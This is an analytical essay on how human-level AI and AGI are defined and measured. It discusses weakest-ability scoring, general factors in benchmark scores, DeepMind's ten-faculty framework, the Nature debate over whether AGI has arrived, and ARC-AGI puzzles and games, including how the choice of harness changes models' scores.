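GPT-5's drop from 58% to 24% comes largely from its zero for memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and a negative p would require dividing by zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a positive floor of one millionth. His geometric mean of 16% matches a floor of one millionth of full marks. If the floor were instead one millionth of a point on the 0-to-100 scale he uses to state the formula, it would be a hundred times smaller and the geometric mean would be 10%.

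The choice of floor alone affects the results a great deal. With ten scores and a single zero, making the floor ten times higher multiplies the geometric mean by about 1.26. Raising the floor from one millionth of full marks to one hundredth increases GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% (or 15% with the lower score for working memory) to about 39%, and its integral from 24% to about 36%.

Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect, but the tests here can't detect competence anywhere near as small as one millionth. A zero usually means a model missed a pass mark. On one set of reasoning puzzles, for instance, a model that does worse than the average person gets 0% however many puzzles it solves. This makes it hard to justify a floor of one millionth rather than one hundredth.

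Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% of full marks for memory storage and is otherwise the same as GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean is 61%, three points higher than GPT-5's, while its integral more than doubles, to about 55% by his formula. A developer working to raise the integral would improve memory storage first, which is what Fourati wants the measure to encourage. But the integral then mostly reflects progress on the lowest scores, where pass marks leave the most doubt about what a model can do.

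The formula also raises a problem when applied to people. An adult with full marks in nine domains and zero in auditory processing has an arithmetic mean of 90% but an integral of only about 38%. It would be strange to say that deafness takes away most of a person's general intelligence. Losing the ability to form new memories, the sort of case Fourati has in mind, is more disabling for many kinds of work. How much a weakness holds back everything else depends on the ability, which neither the plain average nor the integral takes into account. Researchers would have to measure this effect by experiment.

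Weakest-ability scoring also depends more on how the tasks are divided. Fourati recalculates the ten domain scores from their parts using a weighted geometric mean, which lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 19%. Its auditory processing score falls from 60% to almost zero because it scored zero for rhythm, musical judgement and hearing the separate sounds in words. He concludes that even 24% is generous. But the more finely a tester divides any ability, the more likely a model or a person is to score zero on some part.

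As support, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and that these results are closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a different benchmark of hard reasoning questions. This is weak evidence, because a test's designers can make its questions harder or easier, so there is no reason for a score on it to equal the percentage of human intelligence that a model has.

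Fourati then applied the formula to 17 benchmarks from Google's November 2025 evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, covering areas such as coding, science questions, reading charts and long documents. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest integral of the four models, at 67%, not far below its arithmetic mean of 72%. This result can't be compared with GPT-5's 24%, because none of the 17 benchmarks tests lasting memory. Fourati warns that such a score describes only the tests that go into it.

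In the scores he lists, the method of averaging also changes which model ranks higher. GPT-5.1 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 13 of the 17 benchmarks and has a slightly higher arithmetic mean, 58% to 57%. Its geometric mean is lower, 40% to 42%, mainly because it scored 3.5% on a test of finding things on a computer screen, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. In a geometric mean, one very low score can outweigh many small leads, so an error in measuring that score would also matter more.

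### Whether models' scores rise and fall together

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (April 2026) tests whether language models' scores have a general factor, as people's do. It treats models like people taking a set of tests, and uses published results on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores exist, because developers tend to stop reporting old benchmarks and early models were never tested on the new ones. The main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science.

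The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between models. This combination, called the first component, would account for 100% if every model that was better at mathematics was also better at everything else to the same degree. It accounted for 90% in the 19 models, compared with a typical 40–60% in people.

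Part of this is due to progress over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will appear to be correlated. To remove this effect, the study measured each score against the trend for the model's release date. Every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. An earlier and much larger study of 591 models, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, put the figure at 66%. On these benchmarks, models' scores are correlated, and by this measure more strongly than people's.

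The "fall" in the title is less certain. The first component accounted for 92% of the differences among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released from April to September 2024. The study attributes this drop to developers first following the same recipe of larger models and more data, then beginning to specialise. This is plausible, but each period has only seven models with complete results. Four models released from September 2024 on show signs of a second factor that separates long reasoning from broad recall, but that is too few to test, and the statistical check did not confirm a second factor in any of the larger groups.

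The study also claims that, apart from the general factor, strengths trade off against each other. After the first component was removed, the ten correlations between benchmarks had a mean of −0.24, and seven were negative. But the calculation would produce roughly this result even without a trade-off. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the first component, so removing it leaves each score measured against the model's own average, and no model can be above its own average on everything. With five equally variable scores, this alone makes the mean correlation −0.25. The positive correlation that remained between competition mathematics and advanced science is more informative, because the calculation doesn't force it.

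Models can have jagged profiles even when their scores share a strong general factor. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on mathematics, and 10, 15 and 20 on counting blocks. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, yet every model is far worse at counting blocks. The general factor helps predict which of two models will do better on another, similar benchmark, but it can't show how well either will do on an unfamiliar kind of task. The five core benchmarks also don't test vision, hearing or lasting memory.

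### What a human test measures in a model

Most of the ten domains borrow from tests that psychologists designed for people and validated on them. One such test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person works out which shape completes a grid. People's scores on it predict how they will do on many other mental tests. A model's score might not, since a program that could pass IQ tests might be nearly useless at anything else.

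Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the link between reasoning tests and other abilities may not hold for AI systems, so they give reasoning the same 10% weight as every other ability. They treat the matrices as a direct measure of finding abstract rules rather than a sign of overall intelligence. They keep two sets of puzzles private to stop models from relying on memorised answers, and present them both as pictures and in words. In each format, a model gets 1% if it does better than the average person and 2% if it reaches the 90th percentile. GPT-5 got 2% out of a possible 4%. The researchers also advise graders to reword questions and try similar ones, and generally regard a pass on a public benchmark as necessary but not sufficient.

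These precautions deal with memorised answers, but a model could still solve new puzzles differently from people. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for concluding that a machine thinks as people do because its results match theirs. Their main example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments to predict participants' choices. Those researchers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. Da Pelo and colleagues tested other language models on one of these experiments, a standard test of how people learn from rewards. These models had no special training for the task and could only look up a description of how it worked. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, with no statistically significant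 difference. A close match with human behaviour therefore does not show which process produced it.

This objection doesn't matter much for a simple count of tasks. An aeroplane flies differently from a bird, as Da Pelo and colleagues point out, but it still flies. The objection matters more for the AGI score, because Hendrycks and colleagues aim to test whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have. To justify using a few deduction problems to test a model's deduction in general, researchers would have to show that models' results on those problems predict their results on quite different deduction problems.

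Ilić and Gignac sorted 12 benchmarks into four broad abilities and checked how models' scores grouped. They found that the results looked more like accumulated knowledge than the ability to solve new problems, and suggested calling what models have "artificial general achievement". Their 2024 study predates most models that reason at length, so the scores may group differently now.

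## Choosing the people a model is compared with

The AGI score based on ten abilities compares models with a well-educated adult, but people who talk about "human-level" AI often have someone else in mind, such as an average adult, an experienced professional or the best living person at each task.

### From the average adult to the best person alive

One of the more demanding standards comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. To count as AGI in this survey, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that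 most of the survey's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected this by 2050 if it happened at all. A footnote instead describes the standard as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The two requirements differ because a system could outperform 90% of accountants and still do worse than the best one.

No person could meet either version, because they would have to be better than most accountants, most tax lawyers and most translators. A whole career is often too short to get that good at even one of these jobs. The survey in effect compares a system with a whole workforce. That makes sense for predicting how AI will affect employment, but a system could fall well short of that standard and still be more broadly capable than anyone alive.

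Matching the best person at each task is harder still. The world's best chess player and its best tax lawyer are different people, and each needed years of practice that the other spent on something else. Few people meet even much lower standards on many abilities at once. Suppose a test covers ten abilities, people's scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between any two abilities is 0.5. One person in eleven would score above the median on all ten, and about one in 100,000 would score in the top 1% on all ten.

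Pooling people's results also makes the human standard harder for a model to match. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition built around abstract puzzles, states that people with no prior training can solve every puzzle in the set. The evidence comes from panels of two to ten people, so it does not show that a single person could solve them all.

The choice of standard has a large effect on forecasts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites expert surveys in which the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, even though the two standards sound similar.

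Some standards are based on a quality that few people have. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that Hassabis said in February that the arrival of AGI would coincide with "true creativity". In science, this would include coming up with the right questions and hypotheses, which he said separates great scientists from good ones. Most adults would not show this creativity either, though it may be a sensible sign to look for in a machine.

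### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues chose a more ordinary comparison group: adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want to sample widely from the population, but they also want to know how well systems will handle real situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire at school and as adults.

Their framework lists ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it throughout. They also don't list creativity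 as a separate faculty, because judgements of creative quality are highly subjective. The framework from Hassabis's own company therefore measures his sign of AGI only indirectly, through related abilities such as switching between ways of thinking.

Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible, and the questions should be held out, meaning kept private so that no model can have trained on them. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and others should test the limits of human ability. The format should vary too, because a quirk of one format, such as multiple choice, can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the faculty.

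The result for each faculty is a percentile, meaning the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles:

- **Below the median on at least one faculty.** The system has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations.
- **Above the median on all ten.** It matches at least half of the sample on every faculty and will probably do well in many real situations.
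- **At the 99th percentile on all ten.** It matches almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

One possible standard is to require a system to equal the best score in the sample. That score can depend on a single exceptional participant, so it is difficult to put a margin of error on it.

The second profile is a good deal better than an average person's, although it sounds average. Under the earlier example's assumptions, ten people in eleven would fall below the median on at least one task and so have the first profile. A system with the first profile may therefore be no more uneven than most people. To find out, a tester would have to check which tasks it falls below the median on, and how far below.

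Percentiles also give odd results on tasks that nearly everyone can do. All the adults who counted drawn blocks for *BabyVision* got every answer right, so a model that made one mistake in a hundred would rank below all of them, as would one that got everything wrong. A model that fails to count blocks might still have a good percentile for perception as a whole if it reads text and recognises objects very well. Publishing the share of correct answers on each task next to the percentile would help.

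Burnell and colleagues list three main sources of uncertainty. Poor prompts or too narrow a range of tasks can make the results uninformative. A test may also fail to isolate the faculty it is meant to measure, or a model may have seen the questions in training. Finally, the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task, particularly one with many steps. These uncertainties matter most near a threshold. If a system is at the 52nd percentile for memory, with a margin of five points either way, nobody can tell whether it has the first profile or the second. They suggest, as one option, item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for the difficulty of each question as well as the number of right answers.

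Burnell and colleagues test whole systems, so the percentile describes the model and its harness together. They support this choice by noting that the human brain also consists of modules with different functions. But a developer could then raise the percentile by adding a better search tool, without changing the model.

### What the framework has produced so far

All three profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests, especially for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. To help fill them, Google DeepMind launched a competition in March 2026 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Burnell and colleagues invited the public to design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions, with $200,000 in prizes. Entrants had a month and could try their tests on leading models. Google DeepMind promised the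 results for 1 June.

In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon reports winning a prize with a teammate for a test of executive functions. Lothian (2026) describes another entry in the same category in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*. Tests like these could become part of a profile, but they would still need human baselines and independent checks.

*We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 544-prompt reliability test that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. The test measures whether models answer simple questions correctly every time, but does not place them on the human distribution for the ten faculties. No one appears to have published a profile of a real system across all ten by then, so the framework remains a plan for measuring human-level AI.

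### The claim that general intelligence is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), at the University of California, San Diego, argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*, that the existing evidence is enough to show that current language models are generally intelligent. The lead author, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, did not work on *BabyVision*. His co-authors are Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include computer science, linguistics and philosophy.

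*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, from the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes an informal definition of artificial general intelligence: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". The people who start from this definition don't think there is an exact threshold, since any precise line would be arbitrary. They point instead to clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite being far better at sums.

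In an account for the university, Erika Johnson writes that they think general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, cover every task, work as the human mind does or exceed human abilities. "There is a common misconception that AGI must be perfect," Chen told her, but "no individual human can do that." He concluded that current language models have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do.

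The group also argues that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines in the same way. They sort this evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
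- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

In their view, leading models have reached the first two, and the third can't be a requirement because hardly any people reach it. For the first, Johnson mentions a March 2025 study in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people.

The argument works well against the highest standards. If every person who has ever lived would fail a standard, failing it is no evidence that a machine lacks the kind of intelligence people have. But the argument doesn't show that models meet the lower standards, because people and models tend to lack different abilities. An adult who can't solve olympiad problems has usually never trained for them and can still do the many things that nearly all adults can do, while some models that solved olympiad problems could not count blocks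 in a drawing.

How much such failures should count depends on who "a human" is, which the definition doesn't specify. If the term means a typical adult, everyday abilities make up most of the list of tasks, and a model that lacks several of them may not be able to do "almost all" of it. If the term means any human, specialist knowledge makes up much more of the list, and models know a great deal about nearly every field.

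The tiers have a related weakness, because they are ordered by how difficult people find the tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI must advance in a line from narrow skills through human level to superintelligence. For a jagged system of the kind she calls "savant", passing the second tier is little evidence that it can do tasks that are too easy to appear in any tier.

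### Replies to the claim

Daniel Story, one of several philosophers who replied in the comments on Daily Nous, thought the definition shifted during the argument. The group first defines AGI by what people can do, but when critics object that models have no bodies, it calls the objection biased towards humans. It points out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. That is a fair reason to leave movement out of a test of intelligence, but Story's point is that controlling one's movements may itself be a cognitive task people do, in which case a definition based on human tasks should include it. Morris and colleagues' grid excludes physical tasks, while Burnell and colleagues list control of a body or a robot under "generation".

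Another commenter, Will Conner, objected to the group's treatment of autonomy. The Comment accepts that models don't form independent goals, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. Conner replied that this comparison doesn't address whether general intelligence requires a system to form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly, as he thinks it plausibly might. The disagreement is partly about what to test, because a model that only answers questions could pass every exam and still be unable to run a small shop, where much of the work is noticing what needs doing.

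The philosopher Tim Maudlin questioned whether behaviour can establish intelligence. In principle, an enormous table listing a suitable reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. We credit other people with intelligence because we have good reason to think they produce their answers in much the same way we do, and we have no such reason with a computer. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the claim that behaviour can establish intelligence to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of.

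The table shows that a system could give good answers without being intelligent. But no such table could exist, as Maudlin accepts, because it would be larger than the visible universe. A language model is far too small to store a reply to every conversation, so it must work out many of its answers some other way, and we can't tell from the example whether that way counts as intelligent.

In *AI and the human mind*, an April letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as comparable black boxes that we can judge only by their outputs. Scientists don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, and people based the concept of intelligence on the human case. Vannacci argues that a language model's behaviour, unlike a person's, has a rival explanation to intelligence, because engineers designed the model and know that it works by statistically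 predicting the next piece of text. Establishing AGI would require showing that this mechanism cannot fully account for the model's behaviour. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer explanation in Italian, Vannacci adds that a model's complexity makes individual outputs hard to trace but does not make the system mysterious.

The asymmetry is real, but it probably doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Knowing that engineers trained a model to predict text doesn't explain why it can solve a new mathematical problem when an earlier model, trained to do the same thing, could not. Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged. Explaining a behaviour also doesn't make it unintelligent. People would still be good at algebra if neuroscientists worked out exactly how the brain does it. Vannacci's requirement may be impossible for any computer program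 to meet, since a full enough account of how a program works would explain everything the program does.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that AGI originally meant flexible competence that carries over to unfamiliar situations, and that claims of its arrival rely on weaker definitions based on benchmarks or paid work. The history is more mixed. According to Burnell and colleagues, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that could be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence, which is close to the definitions based on paid work. A definition in a 2007 book fits the three critics' account better and includes learning to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built.

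Their evidence on how models judge things is more persuasive. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even when the uncertainty was stated in the material. A test that recorded only the final verdicts would have missed this difference, but a better test could detect it from behaviour, without anyone having to settle what goes on inside a model. Their economic evidence is weaker because it consists mostly of estimates from 2023 to 2025, and businesses may be slow to adopt a system for reasons other than its abilities.

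### One claim under several definitions

*Turing cycles*, a philosopher's blog post, answers the *Nature* question with both yes and no, arguing that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities" rather than one thing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 preprint, details how the answer changes with the definition.

The paper first rates definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria. These are whether a definition can be turned into a test, requires breadth, specifies whether the system must set its own goals, names its comparison group precisely, and keeps results comparable over time. The simple claim that a system beats humans at cognitive tasks rates partial on the first criterion and low on the other four. The ten-ability definition rates high on testing, breadth and comparison group. No definition rates high on all five. The author made all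 the ratings alone and says independent raters still need to check them.

The preprint then applies each kind of definition to a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence is about systems from 2024 and 2025.

| Kind of definition | What it measures | Result for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating people on a chosen set of tasks | Can pass, if the tasks are broad enough and the results hold up |
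| Economic | Doing most economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that systems can replace workers broadly |
| Levels of AGI | Position on a grid of depth and breadth | Emerging, below Competent |
| Ten abilities | Matching a well-educated adult across the whole profile | Fails, largely because of long-term memory |
| Learning efficiency | Picking up unfamiliar skills | Fails, with a best competition score of 24% on new puzzles |
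| No single definition | Nothing, since it rejects any threshold | No verdict |

The performance and ten-ability definitions can both compare a system with a well-educated adult and still give different results. The first requires the system to beat that adult on many tasks, while the second requires it to match the adult on all the main abilities. To set a human standard, a tester therefore has to specify both the people and how much of what they can do the system must match.

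On the narrow question of whether a system is as broadly capable as a person, the stricter definitions have the better case. The looser definition's "many tasks" lets whoever makes the claim choose the tasks, and a pocket calculator with enough functions could beat an educated adult on many of them. Someone who favours the looser definition could reply that the stricter ones have unfairly changed the standard, because a system that does most of an educated adult's work is general enough without a human kind of memory. The preprint treats this as a legitimate argument about which definition should have authority, and recommends that those who make it disclose what they stand to gain. It therefore adds a separate audit of who wrote a definition, who certifies that a system has met it, and who can change it.

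The choice can also have financial consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025 to require an expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Two panels with the same test results could reach opposite verdicts if one required a model to outperform people on many tasks and the other required it to have no serious gaps.

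## Testing whether a model can learn unfamiliar tasks

A system may do well on a list of tasks because it learns easily, or because its developers prepared it for that list. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is therefore a poor guide to intelligence. With unlimited training data, or unlimited knowledge built in by hand, developers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it can handle almost nothing new. Chollet concluded that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills.

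His definition judges that efficiency against three things:

- **Prior knowledge** is what a system has before it starts on a task, such as a person's sense that objects go on existing when something hides them.
- **Experience** is the practice or data a system gets while learning the task.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the cases in the test go beyond the cases in the practice.

Suppose two people learn a card game and end up playing equally well, one after five rounds and the other after fifty. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is the more efficient learner. If the first grew up playing a very similar game, the difference in rounds is much weaker evidence of efficient learning. And if the test only repeats hands from the practice rounds, neither has shown much ability to generalise.

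Chollet's formal definition uses algorithmic information theory, as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence does, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a real system. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. That doubt is reasonable when counting tasks, because a slow learner who has mastered hundreds of skills can do more today than a quick learner who has mastered ten. But no list contains every task people do, and how well a system learns is the best available evidence of how it would perform on the tasks left out.

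### A puzzle and a game

Chollet's 2019 paper came with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop, has since released two successors. The puzzles in the first two versions use grids of coloured cells. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, each showing a grid before and after some change, then works out the rule and draws the "after" grid for a new "before" grid.

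Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe one puzzle in which coloured rectangles with holes in them serve as a key. A person could solve it like this:

1. Compare the example pairs and look at which colours the shapes have in the finished grids.
2. Notice that shapes with the same number of holes get the same colour.
3. Find the coloured rectangle with that number of holes, and see that it has the same colour as the shapes.
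4. In the new grid, count the holes in each shape, look up the colour and fill it in.

The puzzle requires no outside facts, but the solver has to discover that holes stand for colours. Chollet and colleagues found that symbols whose meaning is defined within the task were a major challenge for leading models.

The third version consists of games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers avoid letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

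One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model worked through it in a setup that let it write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added rules for combat and a program to predict where the patrols would go. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen, so that it could find mistakes in its account of the rules. Of the 13 people who played the same game without such tools, nine finished it.

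### What "humans solve 100%" means

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested 407 members of the public in 90-minute sessions, paying them $115 to $150 plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. It kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. Participants succeeded in about 66% of their attempts at individual test grids, or 75% averaged by puzzle. Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between people's performance and their occupation or experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles. This supports their view that the puzzles don't depend on specialist training.

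The foundation had 486 people try 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game. They had one attempt at each game, received a prompt to finish after 20 minutes, and had to stop after 30. A game counted as solvable if at least two people completed every level. The final test has 135 games.

As with the puzzles, "humans solve 100%" means only that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. The figures add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Alberto writes in the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

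Counting only complete solutions understates how well people did. At least ten of the 14 people who played bp35 got through six or more of its nine levels. Even so, the two-person rule is lenient. If only one person in five could finish a game, a panel of ten would still have about a 62% chance of including at least two who could.

The comparison between 100% for people and under 1% for AI is unfair, because only the human figure pools the results of a panel. A fairer human figure would be the average score of individual players. In a forum post, momom2 rightly complains that the technical report contains no analysis of this average, but also calls the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measures to produce a striking gap. That charge is too harsh, because the foundation published its rule and its players' moves.

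### Counting a model's moves

ARC Prize scores a game by comparing the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. For each level the model completes:

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 115%

- a is the number of actions the model took.
- h is the human baseline. ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they took, and uses the one in the middle.

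Each level's score is the square of the ratio between the baseline number of actions and the number the model takes. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores 1% for the level, so blind trial and error scores close to zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

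The formula combines how many levels a model completes with how efficiently it plays them, so a low score can come from not understanding a game or from understanding it slowly. Suppose a model plays the first three levels of a five-level game exactly as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck. It scores 6/15, or 40%. Another model that finishes all five levels, but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each, scores 25%.

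To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model that uses five times as many actions on a level as a typical human. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since finishing the level that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a model stopped on level two also loses its chance at the later levels, which are worth much more.

The median baseline is more demanding than it sounds because it excludes people who got stuck on a level, so on hard levels it reflects only the more successful players. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline. It switched to the median partly because, in at least one game, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the lowest number of actions.

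### Scores from May 2025 to September 2026

The best models in May 2025 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and Chollet and colleagues regard anything under 5% as little more than noise. One of those models, OpenAI's o3, scored 53% on the first set of puzzles, but its low score on the second shows that it had not become generally good at finding rules in coloured grids. Later that year a team from Nvidia won the foundation's competition with 24%, using a small model that had to run offline on limited hardware. By July 2026, according to Alberto, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored over 90% on both sets, so puzzles of this kind no longer separate leading models from people.

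ARC-AGI-3 followed the same course faster.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | ARC Prize's |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | ARC Prize's |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | ARC Prize's |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize's Standard harness |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness |

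The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at launch, when the second-best player still set the baseline. The 0.50% score comes from the technical report as revised in April.

A system much simpler than a language model made some progress first. It scored 12.58% in a preview contest in the summer of 2025, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the series. The system used a neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then explored as many of them as it could. Its score shows that a system can earn a few points on such a test through search, with little understanding of the rules. The preview used different games, though, so the system might not have beaten Opus 4.6 at the launch.

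Astra's results are harder to explain that way. With the Provider Adapter harness and its highest reasoning setting, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had worked out the rules, it generally needed about as few actions as people. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games.

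The notes Astra kept while playing also look like a description of rules. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several coloured mechanisms, the positions of the controls that changed them, and a plan to extend one, retract another and then shorten the first. These notes don't prove that Astra understood the game as a person would, but random search would not produce them.

### One model, two scores

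Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same 55 games, using two harnesses that differ in what they let the model remember. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense a long history.

Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best score on the other harness. The adapter runs also cost less, using 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses.

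OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two memory settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the overall score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's title claims a tripling, so the two figures may not cover the same games.

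The jump to 99.9% suggests that Astra could work out the rules of nearly all these games, and that many of its failures on the Standard harness came from losing track of what it had already found. A model that could not infer the rules would gain little from remembering its failed attempts. People also remembered earlier moves as they played, so in this respect the Provider Adapter harness is closer to the conditions people played under, although they had no notepad or code to help them.

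There are still reasons to use the lower figure. Deciding what to write down is part of managing a long task, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with its own visible notes. The Standard harness is also the same for every company's model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes a change of model with a change of harness. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months.

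Chollet considers it fair to test a model with general-purpose settings that are open to every customer and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. He rejects a harness made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, because the score then partly reflects the intelligence of the people who built the harness. For example, researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few of the public games, and Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, bp35, the model scored zero with or without the harness. Few people finish bp35, but most get through several levels, so the model's zero is a real failure to carry the strategy over.

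Neither of Astra's results shows lasting learning. Training had fixed the model's weights before play began, and what it discovered about a game was in its notes and the session record. A person who finishes the maze with the patrols will probably remember something about it the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues count that kind of memory as a separate ability. ARC-AGI-3 measures only how quickly a system learns within a single game.

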